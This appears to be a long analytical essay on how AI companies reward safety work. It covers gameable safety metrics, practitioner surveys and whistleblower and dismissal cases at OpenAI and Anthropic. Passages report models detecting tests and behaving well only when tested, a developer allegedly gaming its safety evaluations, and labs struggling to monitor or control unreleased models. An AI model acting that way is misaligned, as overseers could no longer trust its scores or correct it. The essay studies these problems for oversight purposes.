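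Some employers also judge staff by whether they use AI at all. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Such a policy could count against an engineer who writes a delicate safeguard by hand because she wants to understand every line. She could satisfy it by running a chatbot on trivial tasks. If her employer measures AI use by spending, she has a reason to waste money. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending per developer on one AI tool rose about 20-fold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

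He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside the output target, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human. A review target also needs care, because a reviewer can click "approve" without reading. Around half of the pull requests at the company had only that kind of approval. Requiring written comments would produce more comments, but many would be about spelling. Managers would learn more by planting a few harmless faults in the code and recording how many the reviewers catch.

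### Safety scores as staff targets

An AI company that decides to reward safety can measure it most simply with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that gives every model a score. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and with the computing power used to train them. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with both, including tests of truthfulness and of robustness to a fixed list of attacks. Scores on tests of bias, and of robustness to attacks that adapt to the model, were much less correlated with capability. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and on the risk of helping people to build weapons.

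A team with a bonus for truthfulness scores could therefore collect it by waiting for the company to train a larger model. To prevent this, the company could subtract the gain that capability alone would predict. Suppose the score rises from 60 to 75, but models as capable as the new one typically score 73. The team's work then probably explains only about 2 points of the 15-point rise. The prediction will be rough if it relies on few models, so a bonus shouldn't depend on a difference that small.

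The models in that study are now old, and different benchmarks may now track capability. But later experience gives further reason to doubt tests that use a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI's models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a bonus for those scores would no longer reward improvement.

A model can also distort its safety score if it detects that it is being tested, because it might then behave well in the test and badly in real use. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus calls the possibility that models can detect tests a "significant limitation". A team with a bonus for clean results could benefit from this without cheating. Engineers naturally keep training changes that improve the score, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test scores as well as one that always behaves well. The team would also have no financial reason to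 make its tests more realistic.

A company can check for this by comparing test results with logs of real use. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of 1,000 test tasks but 8 of 1,000 similar tasks for customers, the test results understate the problem. This comparison comes too late for the most dangerous actions, so the company should also reward people who find signs that a model can recognise its tests, even though such findings make earlier scores look worse.

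Other measures have weaknesses of their own:

| Measure | How a team could game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed benchmark | Train the model on similar questions, or take credit for a larger model | Keep the questions secret and subtract the gain expected from capability |
| Refusals of dangerous requests | Make the model refuse harmless requests too | Score wrongful refusals as well |
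| Success rate of new attacks | Choose weak attackers or give them little time | Let a separate team choose the attackers and the deadline |
| Number of faults reported | Report trivial faults, or split one into several | Have someone outside the team group and grade them |
| Safety checks finished on time | Rush the checks | Repeat a random sample |
| Share of planted faults found | Find out where the faults are | Change them often and tell very few people |

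The success rate of new attacks is probably the best of these measures for deciding whether to release a model, because it is hard to lower without making the model more robust. It is less suitable for setting one engineer's bonus, because it depends on the whole team and on how good that year's attackers were. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewards should be weak when they are based on measures that noisy.

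Planted faults look more promising for individual engineers. They measure the work of looking for problems, so an engineer can do well even in a year when her model turns out badly. But she would be rewarded only for finding the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, so a manager would still have to read some of her investigations, including those that found nothing wrong, and judge whether they were careful.

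## What AI practitioners say they are rewarded for

AI companies rarely publish the criteria they use to judge engineers, so researchers have mostly asked staff. They have done this many times since 2019, usually in interviews about responsible AI. Most participants were not building frontier models, and many worked on fairness or transparency, so their answers are only indirect evidence about robustness.

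### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, published by Deng and colleagues in August 2026, reviews this research. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies in which people who work on AI in industry took part. That left 161 papers, the latest from August 2025.

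Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops, sometimes alongside interviews. Only two ran controlled experiments. The papers therefore contain plenty of evidence about how staff see their employers but very little about what happens when an employer changes its rewards.

More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams doing this work lack staff and money, and must often fit their tests into the product team's schedule. In two recent studies, practitioners said this left time only for superficial bias checks. Interviewees in several others said colleagues avoid the work and choose projects with more resources, which presumably makes the shortage worse.

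This is a count of papers, so it can't show what share of companies or employees have the problem. An interview study with 12 participants counts as much as a survey of 1,000. Deng and colleagues also report that more than 120 papers describe a lack of training or expertise, and a bonus won't help an engineer who doesn't know how to test for a fault. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had written papers of the kind they were reviewing. But many researchers reported the complaint in studies from 2019 to 2025, so it is very unlikely to come from only a few unhappy teams.

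### What has improved

The review also records progress. In the early studies, responsible-AI work usually depended on a keen individual who took it up on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and written company policies. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. A change in who took part can't explain that difference.

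Rewards have changed most clearly for documentation. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers often found that teams kept no record of how they had tested a model for harm, partly because nobody had an incentive to. In some recent studies, employers had made good documentation a performance target for certain staff, which motivated those staff to keep up the laborious work.

Documents are easy to check, however, so documentation is the safety work that employers can most easily reward. Employers who reward it may still not reward a careful investigation that ends in a false alarm. Practitioners in other studies worried that documentation was turning into a compliance exercise. Employers could reduce that risk by asking, at each review, which decisions a document had changed.

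Regulation has also helped, since managers can imagine a fine even if they have never seen the harm that a safety test prevents. According to Deng and colleagues, staff frequently win support for their work by warning managers about legal risk, and companies create roles and set aside resources even for laws that aren't yet in force.

### What performance reviews leave out

Rakova and colleagues asked interviewees what their company's system of reviews and pay tries to get people to do, and what it actually gets them to do. They didn't tally the answers separately, but most interviewees saw a mismatch between their company's stated mission and the incentives of individuals and teams.

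Interviewees said that responsible-AI work did not count in performance reviews. Those in product teams often had to express its value in standard measures such as clicks or new users, which didn't suit the work. Some also said that their employers rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. Under that system, an engineer would get less credit for quickly removing a risky feature than for spending months building a filter around it.

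Only 4 of the 26 interviewees worked in engineering, and some of the details are probably out of date because several companies have created formal roles since 2019. More recent evidence suggests that launches still matter a great deal.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Product managers set a software team's priorities and prepare its products for release. One interviewee, frustrated at being unable to release an AI product, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The paper quotes only this interviewee as linking promotion to shipping, but others frequently described a conflict between achieving measurable short-term results and preventing later harm.

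In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said generative AI was hard to use responsibly because it was unclear what responsibility looked like. Another common answer was a lack of resources or tools (46 percent), followed by a lack of training (39 percent) and a lack of incentives (37 percent). But 27 percent said they faced no challenges, so at least 12 people must have given both that answer and unclear responsibility, unless one of the figures is wrong. Still, respondents cited unclear expectations about twice as often as missing incentives. An employer that offers a bonus for "responsible" work before saying what that means will probably get whatever work is easiest to describe as responsible.

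### Data work and model work

AI practitioners say their field neglects data work as well as ethics. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States. Their projects included systems for detecting cancer and allocating loans. The researchers concluded that data is the most undervalued and least glamorous part of AI, even though a model trained on bad data can harm patients or borrowers.

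Sambasivan et al. studied what they call data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes more problems later. According to *Sambasivan et al. 2021*, a set of unsigned notes on their paper, 92 percent of the practitioners in the study had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 percent had experienced two or more in a single project.

Checking data is closer to robustness work than most of the fairness tests in this literature are. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners, and nobody checks whether the new images match the ones a cancer model was trained on. Because the model passed its original tests, the fault may go unnoticed until doctors find tumours it missed. By then, the engineer who skipped the check may have been promoted for launching the model.

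The interviews took place before most companies built products on large pre-trained models, and practitioners' daily work with data has changed since. It is also unclear how much rewards contributed to the neglect of data work. Many engineers find models more interesting than data, and they might still avoid data work even if it were rewarded equally.

### Everyone expects someone else to decide

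Engineers often assume that a product manager has the authority to act on their concerns. Smith and colleagues cite *It's about power* (2023), by Widder and colleagues, in which software engineers saw product managers as the decision-makers they had to convince before some ethical measures could go ahead. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior managers. Some, usually in larger companies, assumed another team was already responsible for the issue. One said he trusted that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him.

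An engineer can report a fault to her product manager, who assumes that the compliance team is handling it, while the compliance team waits for a decision from senior management. Each of them can honestly claim to have acted properly. Paying the engineer for her report wouldn't help much, because the failure came after she made it. The company would do better to name one person who must accept or reject each serious report by a set date, and to assess those decisions in that person's performance review.

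### Which safety practices depend on rewards

Smith and colleagues also asked survey respondents which of eight practices they had adopted and whether their employers offered clear incentives for responsible use of AI. They tested whether people with such incentives were more likely to have adopted each practice, controlling for company size and industry.

| Practice | Share who had adopted it | More common with clear incentives? |
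|---|---:|---|
| Protecting private data | 47% | No clear link |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% | Yes |
| Asking about a model's data or limits | 38% | Yes |
| Documenting data or models | 31% | No clear link |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30% | Yes |
| Testing for bias | 30% | Yes |
| Auditing AI tools | 25% | Yes |
| Adversarial testing or red-teaming | 14% | Yes |

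Smith and colleagues consider the two practices without a clear link to incentives to need few enough resources for one person to take up alone. Audits and red-teaming need staff, tools and a manager's approval. This difference fits the two-task model, in which people skip unrewarded work when it takes time away from rewarded work. It also suggests that robustness needs deliberate rewards more than some other kinds of safety work do, since red-teaming is expensive and was the rarest practice in the survey.

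Commitment from leaders, stated principles and written policies were each also associated with higher adoption of all eight practices. The largest difference was in red-teaming, where the odds (the number of people who did it divided by the number who didn't) were 14 times as high if the employer had a policy on generative AI.

Smith and colleagues describe this as making some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates it. If 5 percent of people without a policy did red-teaming, odds 14 times as high would mean that about 43 percent of people with a policy did, or roughly nine times the share. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 respondents had done any red-teaming.

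The survey also can't show that policies or incentives caused the testing. A company that takes AI risks seriously may write a policy, reward safety work and hire a red team in the same year. Smith and colleagues raise a similar possibility and say their data can't confirm it. Respondents described both their employer and their own conduct, so those who generally view their company favourably may have ticked more boxes on both lists.

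The 14 percent figure doesn't show how many AI developers test their models against attack, because only half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, a quarter worked in product marketing, and many used AI only as a tool in their daily work. Google funded the study, and a large technology company in California sent the interview invitation to its staff and partners, although the researchers promised that the company wouldn't see the data.

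### The personal cost of pressing for safety

Without formal rewards, safety work depends on people who are willing to take personal risks. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers in technology companies, calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support through personal influence in workplaces that prioritised products and their performance metrics. Having little institutional support often put them at high personal risk, which may be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

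Rakova and colleagues report from their interviews that some volunteers risked their own career progress by investigating possible bias in models close to release. A few interviewees described stress connected with the work. Some had left their organisations within a year of being interviewed, though the researchers don't say why. Rismani and Moon cite a writer who considers bravery the most important quality in an AI ethicist.

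An engineer who relies on managers' goodwill to be heard has to ration her objections. If she expects them to listen to three a year, she will save those for the problems that worry her most and won't report minor faults, such as an odd log entry. The company would hear about more of these faults if reporting them were a routine part of the job and didn't depend on personal influence.

### Staff at frontier developers

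Less research has been done inside frontier developers. Deng and colleagues note that most existing research concerns older kinds of machine learning, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places future studies should cover. They suggest that the fast pace and high stakes at these companies may produce different problems.

The best-known account from this group is a 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee blamed their lab's lax approach to safety on its wish not to slow its work on more powerful systems. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that some lab employees were extremely concerned about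 how managers' incentives affected key decisions.

The Gladstone report also cites an expert with direct knowledge of one developer who believed the company was gaming its safety evaluations. A developer can do this by training a model to pass questions known in advance, which may only teach the model to hide the dangerous behaviour. If the expert was right, this developer didn't need a bonus to start treating safety evaluations as tests to pass. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because neither the expert nor the company is named.

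Many of the employees who confided in Gladstone expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Whistleblower laws and cash awards do little to ease this fear. A law may prevent a company from dismissing an engineer, but managers can still stop asking for her opinion. The employees who most want to make AI safer may therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent in public. A company that wanted to hear from them could guarantee that anyone who raises a concern can still attend the meetings where managers decide on releases.

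Gladstone's interviews can't show how common these views were. Perrigo doesn't say how many of the 200 experts worked at AI companies or how many of those were worried. The four companies didn't immediately respond to his questions. Harris described Gladstone as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe, so worried staff may have been more willing than others to talk. The interviews also predate every current frontier model.

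Companies could collect better evidence themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published safety plans, singles out xAI's plan for mentioning employee surveys. But xAI surveys its staff for predictions about AI, such as new capabilities and benchmark results. The company could easily add the two questions that Rakova and colleagues asked. Staff would answer more frankly if an outside body ran the survey and published the results, because xAI's promise of anonymous reporting covers concerns about noncompliance but not complaints about promotion.

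### What the interviews can't settle

Researchers know little about the people who declined to talk to them. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 engineers think that it punishes safety work. If 20 percent of them agree to an interview but only 5 percent of their colleagues do, 20 of the 65 interviewees will hold that view, which is almost a third, compared with a tenth of all the engineers. The bias can also make a problem look rarer than it is, because engineers with the most to lose may refuse to take part and those who have resigned rarely appear in studies of current employees. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through earlier participants may have brought in people with an unusual interest in responsible AI.

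People can also be wrong about their own motives. An engineer who skipped a test because it was dull may blame the promotion system, and a manager who cares mostly about launches may blame a shortage of resources. Company records, such as the pull requests that He and colleagues counted, can show what engineers did but not why. A convincing study would combine such records with people's own explanations. For example, a company could give credit for safety investigations in a randomly chosen half of its teams, compare how many planted faults each half found, and ask the engineers what had changed.

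Findings about fairness may also apply only partly to robustness. Both kinds of work compete with launches for time, and both prevent harms that a manager may never see. But an engineer who gets a model to leak a customer's emails can demonstrate the fault in a minute, while one who finds that it rejects slightly more loan applications from women may face weeks of argument over the right measure. Customers who give an AI agent access to their email also have an obvious reason to care about its security. Robustness work may therefore be somewhat easier to reward than the fairness work discussed in most of these interviews. The survey results are mixed. Two surveys in the 2026 review found that practitioners ranked fairness below reliability and safety, while two others found it among their higher priorities.

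Catastrophic risks differ from both. An engineer who studies whether a model could escape its developer's control may have no past accident to point to and no customer asking for the work, so a manager who judges staff by visible results has even less to go on. But frontier developers do hire people specifically to study such risks, and those researchers, unlike the volunteers of 2019, may be promoted for a paper or a new test. Whether they are better or worse off than the fairness specialists may well depend on whether their findings delay a launch.

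## Case reports from AI companies: what happens to people who raise concerns

Frontier developers pay researchers largely in shares, so a researcher may lose money if her findings delay a launch, and far more if her employer dismisses her. Since 2024, several people at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described what they lost by speaking up or leaving. OpenAI disputes some of these accounts, and outsiders can't check the most important details.

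### How much is at stake

OpenAI's share-based pay reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large grants can raise an average, so a typical engineer may well have received less.

Suppose an engineer joins with $6 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. After two years, $3 million is still unvested, and she would lose it if she were dismissed. If she thinks that reporting a serious fault carries a 5 percent risk of dismissal, her expected loss from reporting is $150,000. Reducing the risk to 1 percent would cut that loss by $120,000.

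The expected cost of $150,000 is too high if she could easily find another job, because she would have had to work two more years for the $3 million. If a rival would pay her $1 million in shares over those two years, she would lose $2 million, and the expected cost would fall to $100,000. But if her employer tells people that she leaked secrets, the rival may not hire her.

Many companies also make new employees wait before any shares vest. OpenAI has reportedly removed its six-month wait. Under the old rule, the engineer would have left with no shares if OpenAI had dismissed her after five months. She would now keep $625,000 worth but still lose the remaining $5.4 million. The change means new staff get paid for work they have already done, but it reduces what she would lose in a dismissal by only about a tenth.

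### Paying risk evaluators in cash

One proposed remedy is to pay risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release, in cash instead of shares. If an evaluator holds $3 million of shares and expects the price to drop 2 percent if she blocks a release, she expects to lose $60,000 by blocking it, even if nobody resents her decision. If she had no shares, she would lose nothing directly.

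Being paid in cash protects her less against the risk of dismissal. If she earned $1.5 million a year in cash and needed a year to find a similar job, a 5 percent risk of dismissal would still cost her $75,000 in expected pay.

There are also practical objections to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares. A company that spends more than it earns may not have the cash, and good evaluators may prefer a product team where they could get rich if the company succeeds. Shares also give evaluators some reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin their employer, although deferred cash could do the same. The company would also have to decide what to do about shares evaluators already own, including shares in competitors.

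Paying in cash rather than shares makes sense for the few people who sign off on releases, since their judgement is worth little if it depends on the share price. It wouldn't help the product engineers who often see a fault first.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Employees who resign normally keep such shares, even if they later criticise their former employer. The promise also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

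Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company in future. Eight people known for their concerns about AI safety, including Kokotajlo, had recently left.

After the Vox report, OpenAI withdrew the terms and released former staff from the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. If a former employee with $2 million in vested shares thought there was a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would enforce the agreement, her expected loss from refusing to sign would be $200,000.

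### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner disputes the charge. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* retells his account that his trouble began earlier, when he sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak security after a major security incident. He says the human resources department officially warned him for sending it. Before dismissing him, the company questioned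 him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

He doesn't deny sharing a document, so the dispute is over whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason he was fired. Office politics could also have played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist involved in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

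The warning may matter more than the dismissal. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for taking a concern to its own board, where a company should most want concerns raised. Colleagues who learned of the warning would have had good reason to keep their own concerns from the board, whatever they thought of the leak.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* includes the letter's full text.

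They asked companies to make four commitments:

- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish critics by interfering with their vested shares.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

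The second request concerned a problem that had recently come up at OpenAI. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators looking into Altman's removal and return.

The fourth is the hardest to accept. An AI company has good reason to keep its designs secret, and an employee who raised a mistaken alarm could expose them to competitors or hostile governments. The signatories tried to limit that risk by making publication a last resort and asking people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But someone would still have to decide when the other channels had failed, and an impatient employee would probably disagree with her employer about that.

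All four current OpenAI employees who signed the request for protection did so anonymously, evidently because they expected some repercussions if they gave their names. OpenAI responded that it valued debate and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he left with no shares because he had worked there for four months and shares vest only after six. If the engineer with the $6 million grant had left after four months, they would have given up $500,000 for work already done. By staying quiet for two more months, they could have collected $750,000. A waiting period like this makes staying quiet most profitable just before the first shares vest.

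Coxon cited the loss as evidence of his sincerity, saying he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. The loss does make his warning more believable, since someone who only wanted publicity could have waited. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning about the whole industry would be unlikely to raise their price.

He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about what the race might lead it to do later. His case shows what someone can lose by leaving early, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic punishes critics. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly supported slowing frontier research.

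Equity can also make it easier to speak out. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had spent years at their companies and presumably left with vested shares. An engineer with several million dollars can risk offending a future employer more easily than a new recruit with rent to pay.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had publicly expressed alarm about AI. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

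The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni had argued that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and had discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

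On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

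The researchers say they received no written explanation. The reasons they say they heard differ:

| Researcher | Reason given, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He worked with the knowledge of executives and board members |
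| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak says he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

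OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. It referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but didn't describe it. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the email wasn't itself a problem.

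Any decisive evidence is therefore inside OpenAI. The newsletter writer thezvi sympathizes with the three researchers but acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company may have legal or ethical reasons to withhold it. Not all of the researchers claim to know what happened. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

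Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not simply punishing dissent. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that the other signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of frontier developers' staff. If OpenAI had wanted to dismiss everyone who publicly disagreed with it, it would have had to dismiss many more people.

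### When a confidentiality rule falls on critics

Even a fair leak investigation would probably catch a disproportionate number of safety advocates, because their work brings them into contact with outsiders. Suppose 80 percent of a company's outspoken safety researchers talk to outside groups, compared with 10 percent of its other employees. If 3 percent of those who talk to outsiders in each group break the rules and lose their jobs, the company dismisses 2.4 percent of the outspoken researchers and 0.3 percent of the other employees. The outspoken researchers are then eight times as likely to lose their jobs, although nobody has punished them for their opinions.

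A list of dismissed critics can't show why the company dismissed each of them. But their colleagues can become more careful without knowing the reason. If they can't tell which conversation got someone fired, they will avoid permitted conversations as well as forbidden ones.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The three wrote in their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that employees no longer knew where they stood. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

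Korbak's report is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. It is still plausible, because the school employees Fiorin studied were less likely to report absences if they feared repercussions. The case can't show how many OpenAI engineers have decided to say nothing, because nobody outside the company knows how many had a concern.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to talk to the press. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Axios reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that the two companies were struggling to control their unreleased models. Employees told Axios they feared company leaders would put profits before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

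The article doesn't name those employees. Anonymous sources can alert the public without risking their jobs, but engineers can't ask them which test failed or how to reproduce the result. On the day the article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time in premarket trading. The timing may be a coincidence, but colleagues who hold shares could resent the people who talked.

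### What happened next

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman to promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire people who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked what the three researchers had shared, why this was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

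Critics also accused OpenAI of contradicting itself. In September Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Koch et al. (2026) argue in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. This argument assumes that the researchers shared only what the promise covered, which OpenAI denies. Even so, an employee who had heard about both the promise and the reported firings would reasonably wait for written rules before talking to an evaluator.

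On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's researchers, such as unreleased models and monitoring records. The terms for talking to employees are stricter. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

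If an engineer on another team thinks a safety test is badly designed, she can tell an assessor only if she is willing to let OpenAI find out. The arrangement therefore offers her little that she couldn't get from her own manager. Engineers whose managers have ignored them most need an outside listener, but they are the least likely to be on a company-approved list.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumours and still lets readers see that something is missing. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It also says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects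 to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic took a different approach in October, when it announced that METR staff would get employee-like access to its offices, tools and systems. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. This makes it much easier for Anthropic engineers to tell which conversations are safe. But the exception covers the kind of problem that worried Balesni. An engineer who thinks a new architecture will make a model impossible to monitor may not be able to explain why to METR.

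### Company policies on raising concerns

Published policies on raising concerns generally forbid retaliation and offer an internal channel, but they differ in scope. OpenAI's policy, published in 2024, gives staff an anonymous hotline. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, let staff anonymously report breaches of the plan to the officer in charge of it. Reports about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. xAI promises anonymous reporting of noncompliance. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a suspected violation.

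A channel only for reporting breaches of a safety plan doesn't help an engineer who thinks the plan itself is too weak. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, so a company's own policy adds most when it covers concerns or people the law leaves out.

Outsiders also have little way to tell whether companies keep these promises. OpenAI's supplier code of conduct requires suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide whistleblower channels. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI itself follows those practices and to whom its channels report.

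None of the four companies appears to publish how many concerns its staff raise or what happens to the people who raise them. A company could report, for example, that staff raised 40 concerns in a year, that 25 led to a change, and that 10 percent of the people who raised them had left within a year, compared with 8 percent of similar colleagues. With so few people, a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance, but a gap of 30 points that persisted for several years would be hard to dismiss. An outside body should compile the figures, since the company has an interest in making them look good.

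The policies could also protect equity directly. A company could promise that if it dismisses someone within a year of her raising a safety concern, her shares will keep vesting until an independent arbitrator has heard the reasons. If the arbitrator finds that the concern contributed to the dismissal, she keeps the shares. If the engineer with $3 million unvested expects to win four such cases out of five, her expected cost of reporting falls from $150,000 to $30,000.

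The arbitrator could examine confidential evidence that a company won't publish, which would also help an employer that had a good reason for the dismissal. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might raise a concern just to keep her shares, so the arbitrator would need to see performance records from before the report. A company that never dismisses people for raising concerns, as OpenAI says of itself, would give up little by making the promise.

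## Case reports from AI companies: who gets the time and authority to fix problems

An engineer who reports a fault and keeps her job still can't fix it alone. She needs colleagues, computing power and time before the release, and someone must have the authority to stop the work in the meantime. Frontier developers have made promises about some of these. In the case of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had to decide whether to stop a test.

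### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never got it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the pledge.

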